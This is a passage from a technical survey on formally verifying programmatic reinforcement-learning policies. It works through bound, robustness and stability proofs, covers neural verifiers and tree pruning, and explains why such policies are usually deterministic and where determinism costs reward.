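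The quadruped program ends by adding random noise to all twelve of its actions, with a comment that this is for fine-tuning. This makes the policy stochastic, although nobody intended that. The noise follows a normal distribution, which has no upper or lower limit, so even the simple property "this action never exceeds 5" is false in principle. A true version would have to be about the probability that the action exceeds 5.

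Running the code in simulation only tests it, so it doesn't fill the gap. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems in which language models act through code, lists verification beyond feedback from execution as an open problem. One fairly obvious remedy for controllers would be to accept only programs in a subset of Python that a solver can handle, and to reject the rest before tuning. That subset would in effect be another sketch, though probably much looser than the grammar of PID controllers that Verma and colleagues wrote for the car.

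## What can be proved about a programmatic policy

Writing a policy in a language that solvers can handle makes proofs possible, but we still have to choose what to prove. Some properties concern only the program, such as a limit on the size of its output. Others concern the closed loop, in which the policy and its environment affect each other, and proving these also requires a model of the environment. The table lists five properties, roughly from weakest to strongest.

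| Property | Claim | What the proof needs besides the program |
|---|---|---|
| Output bounds | The action never leaves a given range | Ranges for the inputs |
| Smoothness | The action changes little from one step to the next | A limit on how fast the inputs change |
| Robustness at a point | The action stays the same for all inputs close to a given one | The input in question |
| Closed-loop safety | The system never enters a bad state | A model of the environment and a set of starting states |
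| Stability | The system settles at its goal | A model of the environment, over unlimited time |

The order is only rough, because a stronger property doesn't always imply the weaker ones. For example, a stable controller may still pass through a dangerous state on its way to the goal.

### Bounds and smoothness for the racing car

Verma and colleagues proved output bounds and smoothness for their racing programs, and readers can check both by hand using the published constants. The acceleration program adds three terms, and its target is 0.44 or 0.40 depending on the branch. If every engine reading lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic gives a lower bound on the output by adding the smallest values of the terms, and an upper bound by adding the largest.

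| Term | Target 0.44 | Target 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.97 × current error | −2.223 to 1.747 | −2.382 to 1.588 |
| 0.01 × sum of five errors | −0.028 to 0.022 | −0.030 to 0.020 |
| 48.79 × (previous − latest reading) | −48.79 to 48.79 | −48.79 to 48.79 |
| Total | −51.04 to 50.56 | −51.20 to 50.40 |

Whichever branch runs, the output stays between about −51.2 and 50.6. The published bounds are −54.53 and 53.03, which are looser but also true.

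Interval arithmetic gives slightly wider bounds than necessary because it treats each term separately. To reach −51.20, the previous reading would have to be 1 in the sum and 0 in the last term. The true minimum is −51.19. We can avoid this error by first combining the coefficients of each reading. For the steering program from the same track, with TrackPos between −1 and 1, the coefficients are 51.00 for the latest reading, 49.93 for the one before it and 0.05 for each of the other three. They add up to 101.08, which is the steering bound in the paper.

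Verma and colleagues say that these bounds are not very useful in TORCS, because the simulator clips every action to a fixed range. Reaching the extreme values would also require the engine reading to jump from one end of its scale to the other in a single time step. Such bounds would matter more on a machine that does not clip its actions.

The smoothness property has a condition attached. If the last six engine readings differ from one to the next by less than 0.006 in total, then the last two acceleration outputs differ by less than 0.49. Within one branch, the worst case is that the whole change happens in the latest reading, since that reading affects all three terms:

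$$(3.97 + 0.01 + 48.79) \times 0.006 \approx 0.317$$

The condition puts no limit on TrackPos, so the car may also cross the line between the two branches at the same moment. That shifts the target by 0.04 and changes the output by a further

$$(3.97 + 5 \times 0.01) \times 0.04 \approx 0.161.$$

The total is about 0.48, just inside the published bound, and a third of it comes from switching branches. The property still holds after clipping, because clipping can only bring two actions closer together. But the condition is narrow enough to exclude a rise of 0.01 in a single step, which flipped the sign of the output in an earlier example.

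For steering, the paper gives a bound of 0.11 on the change in output when TrackPos changes by less than 0.006 in total. The bound is for one of the steering programs in the appendix, but neither of the two printed programs satisfies it. If TrackPos has been 0 for several steps and then moves to 0.0059, the output changes by 0.30 in the program for Aalborg and by 0.28 in the one for CG-Speedway-1. Perhaps the proof concerned another version of the program, or the paper has a misprint. A proof applies only to the exact formula given to the solver, so a published proof is hard to check without that formula.

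The steering proof limits how much the steering action can change between two consecutive steps. Verma and colleagues present it as a guarantee of the smoothness they had measured, but their measure was the standard deviation of the steering actions, which shows how widely the actions spread over a whole race. The program's standard deviation was much smaller than the network's on both CG-Speedway-1 and Aalborg (0.25 against 0.90 on Aalborg). However, a driver who turned the wheel slowly from one side to the other would have a large standard deviation without any jerks.

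### Robustness at a point

A robustness proof shows that small errors in the inputs can't change the action. Bastani and colleagues call a policy $\pi$ $\varepsilon$-robust at a state $s_0$ if

$$\pi(s) = \pi(s_0) \quad \text{whenever every input in } s \text{ is within } \varepsilon \text{ of its value in } s_0.$$

Software can calculate the largest such $\varepsilon$ for a decision tree almost exactly. Each test in the tree compares one input with a threshold, so each leaf covers a box-shaped region. The algorithm measures the distance from the current state to the nearest point of each box with a different action, and takes the smallest. For example, suppose the paddle is moving up, the ball is at height 41.5, and the nearest leaf with the action "down" differs only in requiring a height below 40. Then $\varepsilon$ is 1.5.

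Bastani and colleagues computed $\varepsilon$ for their 769-node Atari Pong tree at five random states. The values ranged from 0.5 to 2.8, and each took just under 2.9 seconds. They also ran Reluplex, then a leading verifier for neural networks, at the same states. It took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds at four of them and had not finished the fifth after an hour. It also located $\varepsilon$ only to within 0.1, whereas the method for trees was accurate to 0.00001.

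These times are for different policies as well as different methods. The tree's oracle took screen images as input, so the researchers trained another network on the named inputs and ran Reluplex on that. The time also depends on the size of the tree. Plain DAgger needed a much larger tree for the same perfect score, and checking that tree took 36 to 40 seconds per state.

A robust action can still be bad. For example, a paddle that always moves up is robust everywhere. A useful policy has to change its action somewhere, and $\varepsilon$ is nearly zero near the states where the action changes, so five random states give only a rough idea of the policy's robustness. The value of $\varepsilon$ is still informative when the inputs are uncertain, for instance because another component extracts them from an image.

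### A tree that never loses at a simple game

Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, point out that a policy can be robust at every step and still end in disaster, because small errors accumulate over a long run. A proof that rules this out has to follow the consequences of each action, which requires equations for the environment.

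Bastani and colleagues had no such equations for Atari Pong, so they wrote a simpler game. A ball bounces around a screen 30 units wide and 20 high. A wall replaces the opponent, and the player moves a paddle along the bottom. The ball moves without friction, and its vertical speed is always between 1 and 2. VIPER produced a 31-node tree that played this game perfectly in testing.

A game of Pong can go on forever, and a solver can't examine infinitely many steps, so the researchers used induction. They used the solver to check that whenever the ball starts in the top half of the screen, it is back in the top half within 40 steps. The ball's vertical speed is at least 1, which is enough for it to travel the full height of the screen twice in that time. If this holds for every starting state in the top half, it also holds for each state in which the ball returns, so the ball never gets past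 the paddle.

The claim suits an SMT solver because everything in it is piecewise linear. The ball moves in a straight line between bounces, a bounce reverses one component of its velocity, and each leaf of the tree moves the paddle in a fixed way. The solver receives 40 copies of these rules, one for each step, and the negation of the claim. A 31-node tree has 16 leaves, so there are 16<sup>40</sup>, or about 10<sup>48</sup>, conceivable sequences of leaves. The great majority are impossible, and the solver can discard huge groups of them without checking each one.

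The solver found a counterexample that the test games had not revealed. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can oscillate and miss it. Bastani and colleagues fixed this in two separate ways. In one, they found a region where the tree chose a clearly bad action and added a test at the top of the tree to choose a safer one there. In the other, they made the paddle one unit longer, which changes the game, not the policy. After each repair, the solver proved that the player never loses. Every run took just under five seconds.

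The original neural policy did not lose from the position the solver had found, but the researchers note that they could not tell whether it would lose from another.

### Keeping a pole upright

Their cart-pole proof is weaker, although the tree has only three nodes. The task was to drive the cart to the right without letting the pole fall. The researchers wanted to prove that the pole never leans too far from any starting state where the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity are all within 0.05 of zero. The solver proved this in 1.5 seconds, but only for the first ten steps of a 200-step game.

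The proof also used a linear approximation of the physics. The true equations contain sines and cosines of the pole's angle, and the approximation is good only while the pole is nearly upright. This makes the proof a little circular, because it is supposed to show that the pole stays nearly upright. Fixing this would require a limit on the approximation's error. Bastani and colleagues suggest enclosing the true equations between linear upper and lower bounds. They also suggest looking for an inductive argument, like the one for Pong, to replace the ten-step limit.

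Stability is a stronger requirement than not falling, because the pole has to come to rest upright and the cart has to come to rest too. For this test, the researchers trained a policy only to balance the pole, not to drive the cart to the right. Both the network and the tree extracted from it earned the maximum reward of 200, but neither was stable. The reward only requires the pole to stay above a certain height, so a policy can earn the maximum even if the pole keeps wobbling.

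They therefore trained another tree with a different oracle, an iterative linear quadratic regulator. This standard control method computes its actions from a model of the system and guarantees stability close to the goal, at least for the linear approximation. The new tree also has three nodes, but its two leaves contain linear formulas instead of fixed actions.

The proof uses a Lyapunov function, which works like a measure of energy. It is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else in some region, and it decreases along every path the system can take in that region, so the system must end up at the goal. An optimisation method found such a function in 3.9 seconds and showed that the system is stable from any state in which all four quantities are within 0.03 of zero. This time the physics model was a degree-five polynomial, which is more accurate than a linear model but still an approximation.

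The calculation uses only the leaf that contains the goal, so it applies to a single linear controller. The published formula for the stable region takes the region for that controller and keeps the part inside the leaf. This isn't strictly enough, because the system could start inside the leaf and cross into the other leaf before it settles. We could fix this by shrinking the region until no path from it leaves the leaf.

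For comparison, Bastani and colleagues ran a method that checks stability one small piece of the state space at a time. After more than ten minutes, it had covered only 10<sup>−15</sup> of the volume of the region covered by their own method. As far as they knew in 2018, this was the only method available for checking the stability of neural policies.

### How far neural verification has caught up

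Much of the case for verifiable programs rests on comparisons from 2018, and neural verifiers have improved a great deal since. Many of them begin with the same interval arithmetic we used for the racing car, passing the input ranges through the network layer by layer to get limits on the output. Interval arithmetic overestimated each limit by only 0.01 in the acceleration program, but in a network the overestimates build up with each layer and may make the limits too wide to prove anything. If the limits are too wide, the verifier splits the input region into smaller pieces and tries again on each. Newer tools such as α,β-CROWN also get tighter limits by replacing the fixed intervals with linear functions of the inputs.

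Marzari and colleagues compared tools from VNN-COMP, the international competition for neural network verifiers, on policies for CartPole, a simulated moon landing and two aircraft tasks. They tested whether sensor noise could change the policy's action, which is essentially the robustness question that was hard for Reluplex in 2018. Many tools performed about equally well on ACAS Xu, the established aircraft benchmark. On the reinforcement learning tasks, the tools that compute bounds outperformed exact solvers as the number of properties grew, and α,β-CROWN was among those that scaled best.

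So the statement that neural policies can't be verified is out of date, at least for a single decision by a fairly small network with named inputs. The size of the remaining gap between networks and trees is harder to say, because all the policies in these benchmarks are fully connected networks and the survey has no modern version of the comparison between Reluplex and the Pong tree. The problem is still NP-hard for networks, so no known method avoids exponential growth in computing time with network size in the worst case, whereas checking a single decision by a decision tree takes one pass through the leaves.

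The tree has a much clearer advantage when we want to find every input for which a policy chooses an unsafe action. Each unsafe leaf of a tree is a box with explicit limits, so we can read these inputs directly from the tree. For a network, the exact set may consist of a vast number of fragments. On VCAS, another aircraft collision-avoidance task, Marzari and colleagues report that an exact method needed 6,352 seconds. An approximate method called PREMAP found 91% of the unsafe region in 12.8 seconds. On another of the aircraft tasks, PREMAP took 656 seconds to find 79%. Some faster methods find about as much or more, but they give only probabilistic guarantees.

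Closed-loop proofs are difficult for both kinds of policy. The survey describes the growth of the state space over time as the main obstacle and the lack of standard benchmarks as an open challenge. A short program simplifies the policy but not the environment. In Atari Pong, for example, the tree was easy to analyse, but there were no equations for the game to combine it with.

Stability can now be proved for network policies too, by training a second network to serve as the Lyapunov function and then verifying that it has the required properties. Marzari and colleagues caution that this only shifts the burden of verification to the second network, which is as hard to verify as any other.

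Programs probably keep their largest advantage over neural networks where the policy has memory. A recurrent neural network summarises the past in a hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates at every step. Proving something about its next action requires knowing which hidden states can occur. Standard methods include many states that can't, which leads to false alarms or to guarantees too cautious to be useful, and the survey lists the problem as unsolved. The racing program's memory is its last five readings, so the smoothness proof could directly assume a limit on how much those readings had changed. A program with a long or unlimited memory would lose some of this advantage.

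### Trees that software can check and people can't read

The strongest guarantees described above are for trees with 3 and 31 nodes. For the 769-node Pong tree, the guarantee is robustness at five states. Bastani and colleagues report no proof for the largest tree, which has 9,757 nodes and controls the half-cheetah robot.

Size alone doesn't prevent proofs about such a tree. Software could bound its output almost instantly by finding the largest motor command in any of its 4,879 leaves. But a person who spent one second on each node would need over two and a half hours to read the tree, and would probably still have no idea how the robot runs.

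Trees with a size limit earn less reward than their neural teachers on the harder tasks. Ringer and Tokic allowed at most 1,024 leaves, and their half-cheetah tree scored 5,023, while its teacher scored 8,898. On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, the tree scored 1,815 and the teacher 3,917. They think the limit on leaves probably caused the gap. On simpler tasks such as CartPole and MountainCar, the trees scored close to their teachers.

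Their best pruning method counts how often the policy visits each node while it runs. It removes a batch of the least visited nodes and runs the policy again. If the reward has fallen too far, it restores the batch, splits it in half and tries each half separately. The check is necessary because some rarely visited nodes matter a great deal.

On a version of the moon-landing task with continuous controls, the full tree earned 90% of its teacher's reward. A tree with 32 leaves, small enough for a patient reader to work through, still earned 78%, but a larger one with 121 leaves earned only 52%. The standard deviations are very large, from 91 to 158 points on average rewards of 137 to 237, so much of the variation between trees may be chance.

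Pruning a policy for readability can invalidate proofs about it. The method merges neighbouring leaves that have the same action, which is safe because the policy behaves exactly as before. Any other cut can change the policy's behaviour, and the method checks the result only by measuring the reward. For example, Bastani and colleagues added a test to their simple Pong tree to handle a rare situation that had not shown up in the test games. Removing that test would probably not lower the measured reward, but the tree would again lose from the position it lost from before the test was added. To be safe, one would have to rerun the solver after every cut, which should be feasible when a run takes five seconds.

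Readability is most useful for repairs. In *Towards Mixed Optimization for Reinforcement Learning with Program Synthesis*, Bhupatiraju, Agrawal and Singh (2018) started with a deliberately poor cart-pole tree that averaged 9 points out of 200. They edited it by hand so that the cart moved in the same direction as the pole, which raised the average to 104, and further corrections raised it to 200. They judged these edits by running the tree and proved nothing about the result. In the Pong repair, the solver found the failure, people read the tree to find the faulty part, and the solver then confirmed that the change had worked.

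### Turning an explanation into a proof

When a program is readable, it is also easy to accept a plausible explanation as evidence of what the program does. In *Scheduling That Speaks*, the researchers asked ChatGPT-4.1, a language model, to explain one of their programs for scheduling factory jobs in plain English. They call this an optional aid and suggest checking that the explanation mentions only quantities from the program and gets the sign of each coefficient right. An explanation that passes this check still does not prove how the program behaves.

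The paper's separate example of "policy verification" uses t-SNE, a technique for drawing high-dimensional data as a flat map. The map can reveal patterns in how the program chooses its heuristics, but it covers only the plotted states.

For this program, a real proof takes only a few lines. Its first rule is (notation simplified):

```
if 1.00 + 0.79*LD - 0.84*AM + 1.20*AO - 0.84*JD - 1.84*ST > 0
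then choose the job with the most work remaining
```

All five inputs lie between 0 and 1. AO is the share of operations that are available, and ST measures how much the processing times of the remaining operations vary. LD describes the balance of work between machines, AM is the share of free machines, and JD describes the balance of remaining time between jobs. In the researchers' interpretation, the rule applies when AO is high and ST is low, and the program tends not to use it when ST is high.

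The first half of that reading can be proved once we put numbers on "high" and "low". Suppose AO is at least 0.9 and ST is at most 0.2. In the worst case, the remaining inputs are LD = 0, AM = 1 and JD = 1, and the sum is 0.032. This is still positive, so the program always chooses the job with the most work remaining. The second half is only a tendency. Even with ST at its maximum of 1, the sum is 0.31 if LD, AM and AO are 1 and JD is 0, so the program still chooses the job with the most work remaining, which is the rule it is supposed to avoid.

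To determine whether a factory ever reaches either of these states, the solver would need a model of the factory as well as the program. The operations of a job have to run in a fixed order, so AO may rarely get near 0.9 until most of the work is done.

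## Why programmatic policies are usually deterministic

Every proof in the previous section is about a deterministic policy. Verma and colleagues built this restriction into their definition of a policy without arguing for it. There are decent arguments for it from control theory, verification and debugging, but most hold only under conditions that are easy to overlook.

### The best policy in a fully observed problem

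In an MDP with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1, some deterministic memoryless policy is optimal. From every state, its expected return is at least as high as any other policy's, including policies that randomize or use the whole history. Blackwell (*Annals of Mathematical Statistics*, 1962) credited a book by Howard with solving this problem. The usual reference today is Puterman's textbook *Markov Decision Processes* (1994).

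The proof starts from an equation for $V(s)$, the highest expected return available from state $s$:

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big]$$

The bracket is the value of taking action $a$ now and acting as well as possible afterwards. Putting a guess for $V$ into the right-hand side gives a new guess. If two guesses differ by at most 10 in any state, then at $\gamma = 0.9$ the new guesses differ by at most 9, and the next ones by at most 8.1. This update is a contraction mapping, and the textbook chapter *Markov decision problems* bases its proof on that property. Repeating the update takes every starting guess to the same $V$. In each state, the optimal policy takes an action that makes the bracket largest.

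Randomising can't beat always taking the action with the highest value, because the value of a random choice is an average of the values of the actions. If one action is worth 10 and another 6, a policy that takes the better one 70% of the time gets 8.8. If two actions tie, mixing them is also optimal. Memory doesn't help either, because of the Markov property. The policy also has no reason to change over time, because the system looks the same from each step onwards, as the online notes *Infinite horizon MDPs* point out. *Formalising the Foundations of Discrete Reinforcement Learning in Isabelle/HOL* (2021) contains a machine-checked version of Puterman's proof for finite problems.

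### Where the theorem stops applying

A car's speed and position vary continuously, so the racing problem isn't finite. *Measurized Markov Decision Processes* (2024) quotes a result by Hernández-Lerma and Lasserre that covers such cases. Under certain assumptions, if an optimal policy exists, then there is also an optimal policy that is deterministic and memoryless. Some assumptions are unavoidable because an infinite set of actions may have no best member. For example, if action number $n$ earns $1 - 1/n$, the next action is always slightly better.

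Full observation matters more. A policy with unlimited memory can handle hidden state by calculating the probability of each state from the history, as the robot in the row of four squares did. Those probabilities then act as the state of a new, fully observed problem, so the policy loses nothing by being deterministic. But the racing program stores only five readings and most decision trees have no memory, so this argument doesn't apply to them.

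Two papers limit how much randomness an optimal memoryless policy needs. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) proves that the policy can be deterministic on any observation that only one state can produce. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) covers ambiguous observations, which several states can produce. With $|U|$ ambiguous observations and $|A|$ actions, some optimal memoryless policy is a mixture of at most $|U|(|A|-1)+1$ deterministic policies, and some problems need that many. The row of squares has one ambiguous observation and two actions, so the limit there is two deterministic policies, "always east" and "always west".

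The theorem also assumes a single reward and no side conditions. A geometric version of the proof, also in *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control*, shows fairly clearly why. Under each memoryless policy, the agent uses each state-action pair a certain share of the time. Plotting each policy's shares as a point gives a solid with flat faces, and deterministic policies can produce all of its corners. The expected reward changes linearly across the solid, so it is highest at a corner. A limit on average fuel use, for example, can cut off that corner, and the new corners may correspond to randomized policies.

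An exception arises in problems where no single state ever has a positive probability. *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (Feinberg and Piunovskiy, 2018) shows that deterministic policies suffice for these problems even with several criteria and constraints. Intuitively, the state itself can supply the randomness. For example, a program could brake if the sixth decimal of the speed is even and accelerate otherwise. That program is deterministic by definition, but its reader would still have to treat the choice as random.

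The theorem guarantees that a deterministic optimal policy exists, but not that it can be written as a short program. That policy may be a table with a million entries, and the best policy that fits into three lines of code may well be randomized.

### One function and one query

Suppose we know the environment's dynamics and they involve no chance, so that $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$. With a deterministic policy $\pi$, the closed loop is then a single function:

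$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, \pi(s_t))$$

Bastani and colleagues could give the solver 40 steps of their simple Pong game as one formula because each starting position leads to exactly one game, which the player either loses or doesn't.

If the policy instead draws one of three actions at every step, up to 3<sup>40</sup>, or about 10<sup>19</sup>, different games can follow from the same position. A verifier can cover them all in a single query by making each draw an extra unknown in the formula and having the solver look for any sequence of draws that ends badly. But this query ignores probability, so it treats a one-in-a-billion draw the same as a likely one.

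The alternative is to calculate a probability. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the probability of failure within $k$ steps as a recursion. In any state that isn't itself a failure,

$$P_k(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, P_{k-1}(f(s,a)),$$

where $P$ is 1 in failure states and $P_0$ is 0 everywhere else. The property to prove is now that $P_k(s)$ stays at or below some threshold for every starting state, and somebody has to decide what threshold is acceptable. With continuous states, the recursion can't go through them one at a time, so Bacci and Parker group similar states, use intervals of probabilities and settle for an upper bound.

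A deterministic policy keeps verification this simple only if the environment is deterministic too. It removes one source of branching from the closed loop, but others remain, such as a gust of wind or a car slipping on a wet road. Bacci and Parker excluded all sources of chance except the policy so that they could concentrate on it. In earlier work, they had verified deterministic policies whose actions sometimes fail, and they still needed a probabilistic model.

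### When the property is "this never happens"

Randomising doesn't help a policy satisfy properties of this form. If $P_k(s) = 0$, the terms of the sum in the recursion above must all be zero, because none can be negative. Every action the policy might draw therefore leads to a state from which failure is still impossible. A deterministic policy that always takes one of these actions in each state produces only runs that the original policy could have produced, so none of its runs can contain a failure.

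We can pick any action the old policy might take. The argument also holds under partial observation, since we can pick one action per observation instead of one per state and the new runs are still a subset of the old ones. It even holds against an opponent, as long as the old policy was safe against everything the opponent could do. It therefore applies in many more settings than the theorem on optimal policies.

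We have to pick one action, though, rather than average the possible actions. If a car can safely pass an obstacle on the left or the right, averaging the two steering commands may drive it into the obstacle.

The argument fails for properties about reaching a goal. Suppose a delivery robot waits or advances with equal probability at each crossing. Both actions are safe, and the robot is certain to arrive eventually. "Always wait" is just as safe but never delivers anything. If the robot sees the full state, at least one deterministic choice among these actions still reaches the goal, here "always advance". If part of the state is hidden, there may be no such choice. For example, if a robot moves deterministically along a row of squares but can't tell which square it is in, "always east" and "always west" can each get stuck at a wall, while choosing the direction by coin flip eventually reaches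 the goal.

The "never" argument also fails when some risk is acceptable. A policy that fails 1% of the time may be an even mixture of an action that never fails and one that fails 2% of the time, and keeping only the second doubles the risk. Expected reward is also an average, so keeping the wrong action can lower it. The "never" argument is rarely sufficient by itself, because policies usually have to earn reward as well, and one that only had to avoid things could often stand still.

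### Imitation throws the randomness away

Some programs are deterministic because of how people search for them. NDPS, for example, compares the program with its oracle one action at a time. Verma and colleagues trained their oracle with Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient, an algorithm that produces one action per input, so the oracle was already deterministic.

VIPER can work with a stochastic oracle, but its training data still pair each state with a single action. The oracle's probabilities only affect how often a state appears in the sample. Suppose the oracle goes left with probability 0.6 in one state and 0.99 in another, and right otherwise. If we take the value of the state to be that of the preferred action, the two weights are

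$$\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41 \quad\text{and}\quad \ln\frac{0.99}{0.01} \approx 4.6.$$

The second state is therefore about eleven times as likely to enter the sample. The correct label is "left" in both states, so a tree that fits the data always goes left, even where the oracle chose almost at random.

This explains why extracted programs are deterministic, but not why they should be. A program with probabilities at its leaves could be trained to match the oracle's probabilities, much as ordinary classifiers learn probabilities from data. If the oracle randomised for a good reason, such as hidden state, the usual procedure discards useful randomisation.

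### Replaying a failure

A deterministic program is easier to debug. An investigator can rerun the program on its logged observations, get exactly the same actions, and trace them to the line responsible. When the solver found a losing position in the simple Pong game, the tree lost from that position every time, so the failure was easy to study.

Suppose a bug in a stochastic policy causes a crash in 1% of runs from a certain state, and someone attempts a repair. Even if the repair did nothing, the chance that the next 100 runs would all be free of the crash is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. It takes 299 clean runs to bring that chance below 5%.

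Deterministic policies are easier to replay than randomized ones, but the advantage is smaller than it seems. Computers usually produce "random" numbers by a fixed calculation from a starting value called a seed, so a randomized program that records its seed can also be replayed exactly. Replay becomes awkward mainly after a repair, because changing the number of random draws can alter every later action.

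People also sometimes object to chance itself. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives the example of a policy that selects a patient's treatment, where flipping a coin may be inappropriate. Saving the random seed would make the selection reproducible but would not answer that objection.

### The cost of hardening a soft program

Gradient descent can't move gradually from "left" to "right", but it can raise the probability of "left" from 0.50 to 0.51. Some methods therefore train a probabilistic version of the program and make it deterministic at the end of training.

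In a soft decision tree, a test such as "angle > 0.1" gives each branch a weight, and the output is the weighted average of the leaves. Hardening the tree gives all the weight to the heavier branch. Suppose the "yes" leaf pushes a pendulum with force +1 and has weight 0.55, while the "no" leaf pushes with force −1 and has weight 0.45. The soft tree outputs 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10, a gentle push, while the hardened tree outputs 1. Neither leaf contains a gentle push, so hardening removes an action that the soft tree had learned to use.

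In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) measured how much performance soft trees lose when hardened. On Pendulum, where scores are negative and closer to zero is better, a soft tree scored −295 after training and −1,343 once hardened. On CartPole, the score fell from 500 to 128. Small trees that imitated a neural network also did much worse than the network itself. On Pendulum, the network scored −169, while the trees scored −1,251 with up to five levels of tests and −854 with up to eight.

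SYMPOL trains a hard decision tree from the beginning. Whenever the tree acts, rounding turns each test into a strict yes or no. Rounding has no useful gradient, so the update step ignores it and uses the gradient of the underlying smooth function, a trick called the straight-through operator. The tree that gathers experience therefore has the same hard tests as the tree that people will read. On Pendulum, SYMPOL scored −305 in validation and −323 in the final test.

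Marton and colleagues compared the losses using Cohen's D, the difference between two averages divided by their standard deviation. A value above 0.8 counts as large. Over five control tasks, the average was 3.126 for hardened soft trees and −0.019 for SYMPOL. SYMPOL's average makes its losses look slightly too small, because it combines values ranging from −1.035 on MountainCar, where the final test went better than validation, to 0.468 on Pendulum. But an ordinary neural network, which isn't converted, averaged 0.306, so gaps of this size are probably noise between evaluations.

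SYMPOL avoids the conversion loss, but its trees are still small, averaging 50.5 nodes after redundant paths are removed. On LunarLander, the simulated moon landing, SYMPOL scored −57 and the neural network scored 241.

Being able to read the exact policy that acts is useful. Marton and colleagues trained a SYMPOL tree on a grid with patches of lava and a goal always in the same corner. They read the tree and saw that it only kept an empty square to the agent's left and avoided lava, which amounts to following the wall. As they expected, the agent got stuck when the goal and the lava moved. A new tree trained on random layouts solved the changed grids.

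### Making the program discrete during training

Hu and colleagues studied what happens when a program's structure is soft as well as its tests. An earlier method, π-PRL, trains a weighted mixture of programs of different depths, then keeps the program with the most weight, hardens its tests and trains it some more. Hu and colleagues' 2026 method, DiPRL, pushes the mixture towards a single program during training, so that little is left to remove at the end. The table gives average rewards over three training runs.

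| Task | π-PRL, soft mixture | After hardening | After more training | DiPRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey (find a key, open a door, reach a goal) | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| HalfCheetah Hurdle (a running robot clears hurdles) | 250 | −849 | −444 | 724 |
| Ant CrossMaze (a legged robot in a maze) | 363 | −506 | −224 | 220 |

DiPRL does this by penalising the entropy of the weights,

$$H = -\sum_d p_d \log p_d,$$

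where $p_d$ is the weight of the program with depth $d$. The entropy is zero when one program has all the weight, and the total weight of the deleted programs can never exceed $H$. If the kept and deleted programs differ in value by at most $\Delta$, deleting them changes the return by at most $\Delta H/(1-\gamma)$.

Penalizing entropy too strongly is also a mistake, because training may commit to a poor program before trying better ones. When Hu and colleagues set the target entropy to zero, the DoorKey score was 0.61 instead of 0.95. DiPRL therefore targets a small positive entropy and adjusts the strength of the penalty during training.

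The bound covers deleting programs but not hardening their tests, which can lower reward substantially. On the hurdle task, π-PRL had a normalised entropy of only 0.004 before hardening, so there was almost nothing to delete, yet its reward fell by about 1,100 points. Hu and colleagues attribute this to unstable behaviour under hard thresholds. DiPRL did far better on the same task, but low entropy can't explain the difference, since π-PRL had it too. On Ant CrossMaze, the soft mixture still scored higher than DiPRL, but the gap may not mean much, given standard deviations of 180 and 76 over three runs.

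SYMPOL and DiPRL both train stochastic policies. The tests in SYMPOL and the structure in DiPRL become discrete, but each leaf still holds a probability for every action, or a mean and a spread if the action is a number. The policy needs this randomness to explore during training. Afterward, taking the most likely action or the mean at each leaf gives a deterministic program.

### Still the definition in 2026

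The restriction to deterministic policies also appears in work on programs written by language models. Gallego (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, had two language models write Python policies for games in which ten agents share resources. In one of them, Cleanup, apples only grow back if some agents clean a river, which is a burden on the cleaners but benefits everyone. Gallego defines code policies as "deterministic functions" that take the full state of the environment and the agent's number and return an action. He defines the game as partially observable but lets the programs read the whole map, which he calls "a deliberate design choice".

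Determinism probably loses very little reward in this set-up. All ten agents run the same code, and the language model's task is to maximise their average reward, so the program is in effect a single controller for all ten. With the full state available, this is an ordinary MDP, so some deterministic policy is optimal, though it may need a clock because each game ends after 1,000 steps. The agents' numbers can also replace randomness in breaking symmetries, which Bacci and Parker list among the uses of stochastic policies. Ten identical agents in similar positions might otherwise all go for the same apple or all start cleaning at once, but the code can use their numbers to assign them different roles.

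The case for determinism would be much weaker if the agents could see only the squares around them, or if they played against agents running code written by someone else.

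## When a deterministic policy earns less: hidden state, budgets and small programs

The theorem that some deterministic memoryless policy is optimal assumes that the agent sees the full state, that it maximizes a single reward without constraints, and that the policy can choose its action in each state independently. Programmatic policies often violate at least one of these assumptions.

### A corridor with one reversed square

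A standard textbook example has three squares in a row. The agent starts on the first square, has to leave past the third, and loses one point with every step. It can go left or right, but going left from the first square leaves it where it is. On the second square the controls are reversed, so "right" moves the agent left and "left" moves it right. All three squares look the same to the agent.

Only two deterministic memoryless policies are possible here, and the agent never gets out under either. "Always right" moves the agent back and forth between the first two squares, and "always left" keeps it on the first.

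Now suppose the agent goes right with probability $p$ at every step. If $T_i$ is the expected number of steps from square $i$, then

$$T_1 = 1 + pT_2 + (1-p)T_1, \quad T_2 = 1 + pT_1 + (1-p)T_3, \quad T_3 = 1 + (1-p)T_2.$$

The first equation gives $T_1 = T_2 + 1/p$. Substituting this and the third equation into the second gives $T_2 = (3-p)/(p(1-p))$, so the value of the starting square is

$$-T_1 = -\frac{2(2-p)}{p(1-p)}.$$

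This is highest when $p^2 - 4p + 2 = 0$, which gives $p = 2 - \sqrt{2}$, or about 0.59. The agent then needs 11.7 steps on average. Going right half the time is almost as good, at 12 steps. Extreme probabilities are much worse, with an average of about 44 steps if the agent goes right 95% of the time and about 82 if it goes left 95% of the time.

With one bit of memory, a deterministic program does far better than any coin:

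```
if the last move was right then go left else go right
```

This program starts with "right" and gets out in three steps from the first square, five from the second and one from the third, so it works whatever the starting square. A program that counts its steps and keeps repeating "right, left, right" also gets out in three from the first square, but it loops forever if it starts on the second. If one move in ten fails and leaves the agent where it is, the alternating program takes 4.3 steps on average from the first square, while the best coin-flip policy takes 13.

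### How much hidden state can cost

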